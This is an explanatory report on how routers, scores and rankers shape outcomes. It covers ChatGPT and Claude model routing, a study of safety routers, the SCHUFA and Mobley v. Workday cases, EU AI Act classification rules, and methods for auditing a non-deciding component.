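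These models used the information they received far more reliably than the models that read long filings, probably because the tasks were so different. Each decisive notice was one or two sentences long and settled a choice between two options. A risk in a company filing is one of many considerations, and the model has to weigh it after reading tens of thousands of tokens of other text. Merimi and colleagues point out that real news is longer and noisier than their invented notices, so an assistant that follows a real news feed may use it less reliably.

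## Chatbot routers that choose which model answers

A router chooses which model answers a request, unlike retrievers and summarisers, which change the model's input. OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT in August 2025. It has since withdrawn most of that router but kept some automatic switching for safety, and Anthropic also switches models when a request to Claude looks dangerous. A router's effect depends on how many requests it redirects and how much the models' answers to them would have differed.

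### ChatGPT's router from launch to withdrawal

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a list with names such as GPT-4o and o3. GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose a model for them. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a way to deal with the confusing list. GPT-5 was a set of models, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5 System Card* lists separately. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, took the harder ones.

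According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT‑5's router chose which model answered based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. It planned to eventually merge the models into one, which would make the router unnecessary.

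The router failed on GPT-5's launch day. Altman wrote the next day that it had been out of action for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users saw only the poor answers and blamed the model. OpenAI soon let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes and brought back GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Altman expected most users to want Auto.

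Even so, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and among Plus subscribers it rose from 7% to 24%. These are Altman's figures, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) three days after the launch. Few people had been choosing a reasoning model themselves, so changing the default made a large difference.

These figures count people rather than messages. If every free user sends ten messages a day and the router moves one message a day to the reasoning model for each of the 7%, it moves only 0.7% of free users' messages. Some people may also have selected the new reasoning model by hand to try it out.

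In September, OpenAI announced a second use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It planned to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and had better resisted attempts to get around them.

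By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing this system, and users of GPT-4o were reacting strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Unlike the original router, which saved people from having to choose a model, this one could override a choice they had already made.

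On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice". OpenAI separately claimed that its default model had become safer, which would reduce the need to move sensitive conversations to another model. The release note does not discuss safety and mentions only the switching for questions that might need more reasoning.

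Users gained control, but when free users had previously had to select a reasoning model themselves, fewer than 1% used one on a given day. If they behaved the same way after December, most stopped getting answers from a reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people wrongly assume faster answers are better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise.

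### Automatic switching in late 2026

OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. OpenAI's rules now differ by plan, and Anthropic's differ by model.

| Product | Automatic switching |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free and Go | None for harder questions, but users can select Think |
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | None for harder questions, but still possible for safety |
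| ChatGPT Business | Can add reasoning to a quick answer, which users can control in the settings |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | None for harder questions, except in workspaces set up for medical routing |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Sends flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to an Opus model |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Sends a few higher-risk requests to a less capable model or blocks them |

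The Business and Enterprise rules come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. In Enterprise workspaces, older models may still switch for safety or personal finance features.

The October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that, on Plus and Pro, typing "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level but ChatGPT can still switch for safety. By late November, OpenAI had removed the sentence about safety from that page. The removal alone doesn't show that ChatGPT had stopped switching.

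Users who select a model by hand still don't have full control. On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT switches to a weaker model once a subscriber uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. When free users select Think, they get the same model with more time to reason. OpenAI also decides how much time that is. In January 2026, it shortened two of the thinking settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses, and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended. It did not fix the mistake until 4 February, so people who chose Extended got less reasoning time than before for more than three weeks.

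One reason for routing less is that the fast and slow models have become more alike. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 partly to make Instant and Thinking more similar in tone and behaviour.

OpenAI moved ChatGPT users in distress to a model that it expected to help them more, whereas Anthropic's safety switching moves Claude users to a model that is less able to help with, say, building malware. Automated classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, and the flagged ones go to the less able model. A user who wants to write malware gets a worse answer, as Anthropic intends. So does a biologist with a legitimate question about a virus, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. The safeguards on the Opus models are narrower, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

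Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is more useful than refusing it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted its refusals as failures. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers who build on the model can have blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead.

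Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when it limited Fable 5's help with one kind of request, the development of advanced language models. After an outcry, it apologised and announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, Willison reports. The answer may be just as weak, but users who can see the switch know to try another product. Otherwise, they may conclude that the task is too hard for the model or trust a deliberately poor answer.

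### How a router scores a request

A typical router predicts how well each model would answer and how much the answer would cost, then picks the model with the best balance. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, give each model the score

score = (1 − λ) × predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a large model has a predicted quality of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, and a small model has a predicted quality of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the large model scores 0.73 and the small one 0.71, so the large model answers. With λ at 0.3, the large model scores 0.39 and the small one 0.53, so the small model answers the same request. Whoever sets λ has a lot of influence over the answers, and a company that pays for the computing may want a higher value than its users would.

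A router can balance quality against waiting time instead of cost. A safety router can pick the model with the lowest predicted chance of giving a harmful answer. OpenAI listed user preferences and correctness among the signals it used to train its router. It did not mention cost, although sending easy questions to a fast model also saves money.

The predictions are harder to make in a long conversation. If someone describes symptoms of COVID and then asks "what should I eat?", a router that receives only the last message will not classify the question as medical. Giving the router the whole conversation can cause a different mistake, because a long block of code from earlier may lead it to classify an unrelated question as programming. Xue and colleagues trained their router to estimate how much each message depends on the history. It could match the strongest model's quality while costing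 up to 20.3% less than the best competing router.

Part of that saving comes from switching models less often. A model can keep its processed version of a conversation and reuse it at a discount. Xue and colleagues cite Claude Sonnet prices of $3.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 for reused input. Rereading a 50,000-token conversation would then cost 1.5 cents with Sonnet. Switching to a model with a lower list price of $1 per million tokens would cost 5 cents, because that model would have to process the whole conversation as new input.

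A user's history also matters for safety, since a message can look harmless to a system without access to what the user wrote last week. OpenAI has a model write short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to use in rare, high-risk situations.

### The share of requests moved and the difference on those requests

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, provide a simple way to calculate how much a safety router changes. They compare it with a system that sends every request to one fixed model. For any request that the router also sends to that model, the two systems give the same answer, so only the moved requests can make a difference:

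change in harm = ρ × (h<sub>new</sub> − h<sub>old</sub>)

Here ρ is the share of requests the router moves to another model. On those requests, h<sub>old</sub> is the fixed model's rate of harmful answers and h<sub>new</sub> is the rate for the models the router chooses.

Suppose a router moves 20% of requests away from the fixed model, and the rate of harmful answers to those requests falls from 30% to 25%. The overall rate of harmful answers then falls by one percentage point, since 0.20 × (0.25 − 0.30) = −0.01. This change is the router's counterfactual influence, with the fixed model as the reference. An auditor would measure it in a swap test, which replaces one component with a reference version.

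By the same formula, a safer default model weakens the case for a router. If the default's rate of harmful answers on the requests the router moves dropped from 30% to 26%, the router would lower total harm by only 0.2 points. OpenAI's claim about its default would support the December withdrawal if the gap between the models had become that small. Checking this would require OpenAI to publish how many sensitive messages it had moved and how both models answered them.

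Both rates in the formula have to come from the same requests. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, 17.6% of those where its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a plain average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. These figures don't show how much the switching lowered the overall score, because the two pass rates come from different tasks, and the diverted ones might have been easier or harder for Fable 5 than the rest. Multiplying 15% by the 5.2-point difference therefore gives an unreliable estimate of the loss, 0.8 points. An accurate figure would require running Fable 5 on the diverted tasks with its safeguards off.

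### Choosing the fixed model without the test results

The obvious fixed model to compare a router with is the safest one available. Researchers can identify it from earlier data, as a company would have to, or pick whichever model did best in the test results. LLMRouterBench, a major routing benchmark, uses the second method.

Comparing a router with the single model that did best on a test gives that model an unfair advantage. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to about 10% of requests. On a particular test, one might by luck do so for 7% and the other for 13%. A researcher who picks the better model after the test will compare the router with a rate of 7%, which nobody could have been sure of getting by choosing a model in advance. The router had to make its choices without seeing the results, so the fixed model should be chosen without them too.

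Luck is a small part of the problem when the test resembles the earlier data. The advantage grows when the test contains new kinds of request, because the model that was safest on the earlier data may not be the safest on these. This matters for a safety router, which has to handle requests unlike those its developers prepared for.

Bhatti and Vaddina measured the advantage using published results in which 44 models had answered the same 393 harmful requests. Two AI judges had rated each answer, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if either judge rated it harmful. The requests fell into seven categories, including copyright. The researchers trained the router on some categories and tested it on others, with randomly chosen pools of two, three or five models and with all 44. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers.

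| Models to choose from | Fixed model picked using the test results | Router | Fixed model picked from training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router looks harmful compared with the first fixed model and slightly helpful compared with the second, though its answers are the same in both comparisons. In the last row, not even a perfect router could have beaten the first fixed model, because in each part of the test at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, and the researcher could pick that model afterwards.

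### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

Routing worked well when the new requests resembled the old ones. Bhatti and Vaddina also split the requests at random, so that every category appeared in both training and testing. With this split, picking the fixed model from the test results lowered its harm rate by only 0.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points when the categories were new. The router beat even that fixed model, by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average.

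The router had partly learned which models were weak in which categories. On a standard measure of how well it predicted harmful answers, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, it scored 0.86 for familiar categories and 0.65 for new ones. A much larger text-reading model raised the score for new categories only to 0.69. With two models to choose from, a router that relied fully on such predictions would have needed about 0.79 to do as well as always using the one model picked from training data.

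When a router's predictions are this weak, the safest policy is to mostly ignore them. The researchers let the router combine its prediction for each request with each model's average predicted harm, and tuned the weighting on training data. In most cases, the tuning put all the weight on the averages, so the router sent every request to the same model. In 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the number of models, this was the fixed model a developer would have picked from the training data, so the router changed nothing and ρ in the formula was zero.

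The small gains in the table come from the remaining cases, and even there the router usually sent everything to a different single model. When choosing between two models, it used both within a single test in only 0.5% of the pools. A simple rule that picked one model by its average predicted harm achieved 98.2% of the router's gain. A perfect router choosing between two models would have lowered harm by about 8 points, compared with 0.7 points for the real one.

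The size of these effects depends heavily on the data. With two models, the advantage of picking the fixed model afterwards was 4.1 points larger for new categories than for familiar ones, but only 1.1 points larger when copyright requests were excluded. With all 44 models, the advantage in new categories was 11.3 points when either judge could label an answer harmful, and 1.2 points when only one particular judge's ratings counted. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison on seven other sets of safety tests, and the difference met a criterion they had set in advance in three of them. On LLMRouterBench's own data, with all 20 of its models, picking the fixed model afterwards gave no advantage, even when whole datasets were new.

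Routing can't help much when one model is already safest almost everywhere. In AgentDojo, which tests agents that come across malicious instructions while working, the safest setup caused harm in 0.2% of cases and the next safest in 1.1%. A perfect router that chose a model before the task began would have lowered harm by at most two percentage points. Defences made a much bigger difference to a weak model, GPT-4o, whose harm rate on one type of attack fell from 47.7% to 6.8% with the strongest defence. Bhatti and Vaddina acknowledge that AgentDojo can't show what a router would achieve with several models that have different weaknesses, and they found no dataset that could.

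The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, so a company that sent every request to it would frustrate many ordinary users. A router that sent it only the risky requests could avoid much of this, if the router could recognise them.

Routing ordinary questions was probably easier for ChatGPT's router than routing dangerous ones. OpenAI trained it continuously on real use, so most questions would have resembled earlier ones, as in the random split. Unfamiliar signs of distress are more like the new categories. They are also rare, and the formula counts every harmful answer equally. If a router sends one message in a thousand to a different model, it can change the overall rate of harmful answers by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if some of those messages come from people in danger.

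## When the law treats a preparatory output as a decision

Companies that supply scores and rankings can often truthfully say that someone else makes the decision. If legal duties apply only to the final decision, a supplier can avoid responsibility for refusals that its output largely caused. In a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court rejected the argument that the supplier makes no decision. A US judge rejected a similar argument at an early stage of a case about hiring software. The EU's AI Act instead classifies systems by their purpose before anyone uses them.

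### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It calculates the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan, by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it, which she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

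The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a German court, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how to interpret the law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument.

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Another article entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

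The processing was automated because a computer produced the score. The harder questions were whether a probability can be a decision, and whether this one significantly affected OQ even though a lender made the final choice. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. On the second question, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. When a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

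The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so OQ would have no one to ask about it. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has the information.

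The ruling also makes scoring of this kind unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their production.

### What "draws strongly" measures

The Court did not set a percentage at which a bank starts to draw strongly on a score, and its reasoning does not require anyone to measure how many decisions would have been different without the score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 60 of those 97 anyway because of their income or debts, the score caused only 37 of the refusals. The finding that low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases corresponds to the 97. That figure is easier to obtain because it needs only the bank's records, but it can overstate the score's effect.

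The higher figure may still be the right one for someone seeking an explanation. None of the 97 can tell whether the bank would have refused them without the score, and all of them have a reason to check the score for mistakes.

The finding also concerns only low scores. A bank might reject many people with high scores for other reasons, so the score can exclude some applicants and leave the bank to choose among the rest. An upstream component's output can therefore be a decision about the people it excludes, even if it doesn't determine who succeeds.

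The test is awkward for suppliers, because the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. An agency may not know how often each bank departs from its scores. Having a bank clerk approve every refusal wouldn't help the agency much if the clerk still refused almost everyone with a low score. The American hiring experiment suggests that a clerk might well do that.

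### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as human oversight and the management of risks to people's rights. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is if its use is on a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The list includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency calls, but not the ranking of hotels on a travel website, however strongly that ranking influences travellers.

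Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system that does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of the limits of each condition.

| Condition | A task that could qualify | A task that would not |
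| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking information that matters to the decision |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in it | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding unusual results among completed benefit checks | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
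| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending an outcome in that case |

In an example about visa applications, software could qualify if it scans the documents, converts them to text, sorts them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It could not qualify if it also hid documents, ranked them by an evaluation of their content or labelled some as less useful. Software that sends some applicants to a slower procedure because a model rated them as risky would presumably not qualify either, since this depends on an evaluation of the case.

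Even a system that meets one of the conditions loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A ranker that predicts how well applicants would do a job is therefore high-risk, even if its output looks preparatory. The Commission applies the same rule to a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that assesses the risk of goods at customs from container numbers and routes does not profile anyone, because it does not evaluate a person.

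Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They have to document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, where customers can look it up. National authorities can review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Adding a person or splitting the system

Paragraphs 70 to 76 of the draft deal with two obvious ways to avoid high-risk status, one of which is to have a person approve the output. In the Commission's view, human approval alone doesn't change a system's status, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't be a reason to take a system out of the category. A provider can use the person's role as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work, but the provider still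 has to show that it is.

The other is to divide the system into parts that each look harmless. Suppose a supplier sells hiring software as three modules. The first converts CVs into a table of jobs, dates and qualifications, the second scores each applicant from the table, and the third writes a paragraph about each of the top 20. On its own, the converter could qualify as a narrow procedural tool, since converting unstructured data into structured data is one of the Act's examples. But the scores depend on its table and influence who gets an interview. The Commission would therefore assess the three modules as one high-risk system. It takes the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

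A module can keep its exemption if it is separable and its output does not feed into anything that materially influences an individual case. A program that only reminds interviewers to book a room would presumably qualify.

Document search is harder to classify. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists searching and indexing as examples of preparatory tasks, but it also requires the possible impact on the later assessment to be very low. A search tool that returns ten documents from a benefits file of 200 can easily have a larger impact. Like the research agents, an official short of time might rely on whichever documents come first. The Commission's example of a preparatory tool avoids this problem because it retrieves laws and guidelines, not evidence about the applicant.

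Under the draft, a task's role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision" also determine whether it is preparatory. Proximity is a poor guide to influence, because an early screener can cause a whole hiring gap however many steps before the final choice it runs. The rules on ranking, profiling and joint outputs would still apply to most screeners, but a provider that relied on proximity alone could badly misjudge its system.

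### Draft guidelines and postponed dates

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines won't be binding either, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need well-documented reasons.

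The rules for systems on the list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

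Until then, Europeans who lose a loan or a job because of a score have to rely mainly on other law, including the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday under federal discrimination laws that apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday replied that the laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor.

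In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Earlier courts had held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it work employers traditionally do, such as hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

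The court distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that participates in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The vendor of a program that only removes applicants without a required licence might therefore not count as the employer's agent.

It makes no difference whether a person or a program carries out the delegated task. The court compared Workday to an outside administrator whose tables, in an older case, led to higher retirement payments for men. If software were treated differently, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

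Like the EU court, the American court was concerned about a gap in legal protection. At the hearing, it asked Workday to imagine a vendor that deliberately used its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be. The employer in this example lacks the intent that the law requires, whereas the bank in the SCHUFA case lacked the information to explain the score.

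According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. The court had to assume at this stage that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so it did not find that the software had rejected him or discriminated against anyone.

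### The dispute over group claims

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had argued that its software did not recommend applicants or screen them out. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) cites a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job advert and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court held that participating in a decision covers more than automatically rejecting someone.

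The court also held that, at this preliminary stage, applicants could bring the claim together even if some employers gave the ratings more weight than others. Their common allegation was that biased recommendations had forced them to compete on unequal terms. That requires a much looser link to the outcome than in the SCHUFA case, where it mattered that banks refused almost everyone with a low score.

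Workday's attempts to end the case have so far failed. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that a judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. Claims under California law can also proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

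On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it says could include millions of people. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked most of them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

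Workday also argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If the judge agrees, how far each employer relied on the software will matter much more, and the American test will become more like the European one.

Another of Workday's arguments resembles a swap test. The applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. An applicant can fail at both sets of employers even if the software lowered their chances at one, and employers that use the features may differ from those that don't. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with and without each feature. But Workday says the data the plaintiffs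 obtained contain no ages, which is why their expert did not analyse age.

One of the disputed features, Fetch, is a retriever that finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. It would be harder to challenge than a ranking of current applicants, because someone Fetch leaves out receives no rejection and may never learn that there was a job.

### Reliance, purpose and delegation

The three tests depend on different facts. The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the recipient actually draws on an output. The AI Act starts from the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Mobley theory depends on whether the employer delegated a function that it would traditionally perform itself.

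The municipality that assessed a recruitment tool considered three ways of using it. No court has ruled on the tool, but the tests would probably apply as follows.

| Design | Actual reliance | Intended purpose | Delegated function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI removes only people who lack a mandatory requirement | Met for the people it removes | High-risk | Probably not met, because the AI applies the employer's own criteria |
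| The AI also ranks candidates for a selection meeting | Depends on how often staff depart from the ranking | High-risk | Probably met |
| The AI also removes everyone below a cut-off | Met | High-risk | Met |

The intended purpose is the same in every row because the provider sells the same product for the same use. The test can therefore be applied before a sale, when nobody knows how customers will behave. It also prevents a provider from avoiding the rules with a line in its terms of service. The Commission says that a bare statement excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider markets a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything. A customer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

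But purpose can be a poor indicator of influence. The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The system isn't high-risk as a law enforcement tool, even if staff follow every alert, because the firm acts on its own behalf.

Actual reliance is closest to counterfactual influence, but it usually becomes clear only after many people have received decisions. The municipality, for example, could not know before using the tool how often its staff would depart from the ranking. The delegation test avoids some of this uncertainty when the employer openly hands over the work. The test is less clear when staff keep the formal power to choose but gradually stop using it.

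### How narrow the exemption should be

The Commission wants a narrow reading of Article 6(3) because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. The exemption's design supports that reading. A system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if some risk remains, and nobody separately assesses that risk. The provider also classifies its own product and has a financial interest in the result. If "preparatory" covered every tool that leaves the last step to a person, most of the screening and scoring systems on the list could escape the rules.

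The objection to a narrow reading is that it burdens harmless tools. Suppose a benefits office uses software that puts the most relevant letters at the top of each file. The ranking might save staff hours of reading without changing any decisions. But because it involves a judgement about what is useful, the provider would probably have to meet the high-risk requirements or remove the feature. Sorting the letters by date would avoid the problem, but might make the tool worse for both staff and applicants. The rule on joint outputs can extend the burden to a simple program that converts the letters to text.

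A narrow reading of the exemption is easier to defend for components that score people than for those that organise documents. A score directly evaluates the person whose rights are at stake, and the evidence from hiring suggests that reviewers often follow it. The influence of document tools varies much more, and the exemption has no separate route for a provider that has measured its tool's influence. If tests showed that the relevance ranking changed one benefits decision in 10,000, the provider could use that result to support a claim that the task is preparatory, but the tool would still have to meet one of the four conditions.

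## How to audit a component that does not decide

Examining a ranker by itself reveals little about the harm it causes, because the harm occurs through decisions that people or other models make using its output. An auditor has to compare those decisions with the ones they make without the ranker. The auditor first maps where options can drop out, logs what each stage received and passed on, and chooses an outcome measure. The next steps are to sample what the system discarded, shuffle the order of the options, hide scores and labels, swap the component for another, and repeat the tests after updates.

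A hypothetical charity gives emergency grants to people at risk of losing their homes and gets 12,000 applications a year. A filter rejects 10,000 of them, a ranker orders the other 2,000, and caseworkers read from the top and award grants until the money runs out.

### The map, the log and the outcome measure

The map should include steps that nobody thinks of as components. The charity might find an online form that rejects large attachments, a program that cuts long letters to one page, and a point in the list where caseworkers usually stop reading. A map shows where the system could lose an applicant, but it doesn't show how often that happens, and it leaves out anyone who never applied.

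The log should record each stage's input as well as its output. If the charity keeps only the ranker's final list, an auditor can't tell whether a missing applicant ranked low or never reached the ranker. It should also include each model's version, the scores, the order in which the files appeared and how far down the caseworkers read. Even a complete log records only what happened, so it can't show what another ranker would have done. It also contains private details about people the charity turned away, which is a reason to limit who can read it and how long the charity keeps it.

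Choosing the outcome measure before looking at any results stops the auditor from picking whichever measure gives a convenient answer. The outcome that matters often depends on more than one component. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) give the example of college admissions, where it may matter more whether a student gets into at least one college with enough financial aid to attend than whether a particular college accepts them. The auditor also has to decide whose outcome to measure. *From Models to Systems* distinguishes fairness towards the candidates in a ranking from fairness towards its viewers. A hotel website, for example, could treat travellers well and hotel owners badly.

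For the charity, a sensible measure is the share of applicants due to be evicted within a month who qualify for a grant but don't get one. If that is a poor proxy for hardship, as medical costs were for illness, all the later steps will measure the wrong thing, however precise their results.

### Sampling the rejected applications

Checking all 10,000 rejected applications would defeat the purpose of the filter, so the auditor draws 300 at random and asks experienced caseworkers to review them. Suppose they find no wrongful rejections.

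If the true rate of wrongful rejection is p, the chance of drawing 300 files without one is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

So the sample rules out rates much above 1%, with the usual 5% risk of error. But 1% of 10,000 is 100 people, and the charity could have wrongly rejected that many and still got a clean sample. The upper bound for a clean sample is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so finding no errors in 3,000 files would lower it to 0.1%, or about ten people. A single wrongful rejection among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

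A clean sample is even weaker evidence about small groups. If 1,000 of the rejected applicants are disabled, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them, and the bound for that group is 9.5%, or 95 people. An auditor concerned about disabled applicants should sample them separately, and would need nearly 300 of them to lower the bound to 1%.

The calculation also depends on the reviewers recognising every wrongful rejection they read. If they notice only half, the true bound is about 2%, or 200 people. The auditor can measure the share they notice by mixing in known wrongful rejections and counting how many they catch. The reviewers shouldn't know what the filter decided, since people often defer to a computer.

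Sometimes no reviewer can tell from the file whether a case was wrongly screened out. The Swedish breast-screening trial addressed this by waiting up to two years to see which women with clear results developed cancer. An employer can't check its rejections this way, because rejected applicants never do the job.

Random sampling is a poor way to find what a retriever missed. If auditors randomly sample 300 documents from a collection of ten million and find none relevant, the retriever could still have missed 100,000 relevant ones. Auditors can do better by using questions for which someone has already identified the right documents, and counting how often the retriever finds them. This measures recall directly, but only for questions like those in the test.

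### Shuffling the order and hiding the score

The auditor can test for a position effect by giving the caseworkers the same files in random order, or by rotating a short list. At the charity, such an effect could arise because the money runs out before the caseworkers reach the bottom of the list, or because they get tired and judge later files more harshly. These causes need different remedies, and the log of how far the caseworkers read helps to tell them apart. Shuffling can't show whether the ranker's usual order is a good one, or anything about the 10,000 applications that never reached the list.

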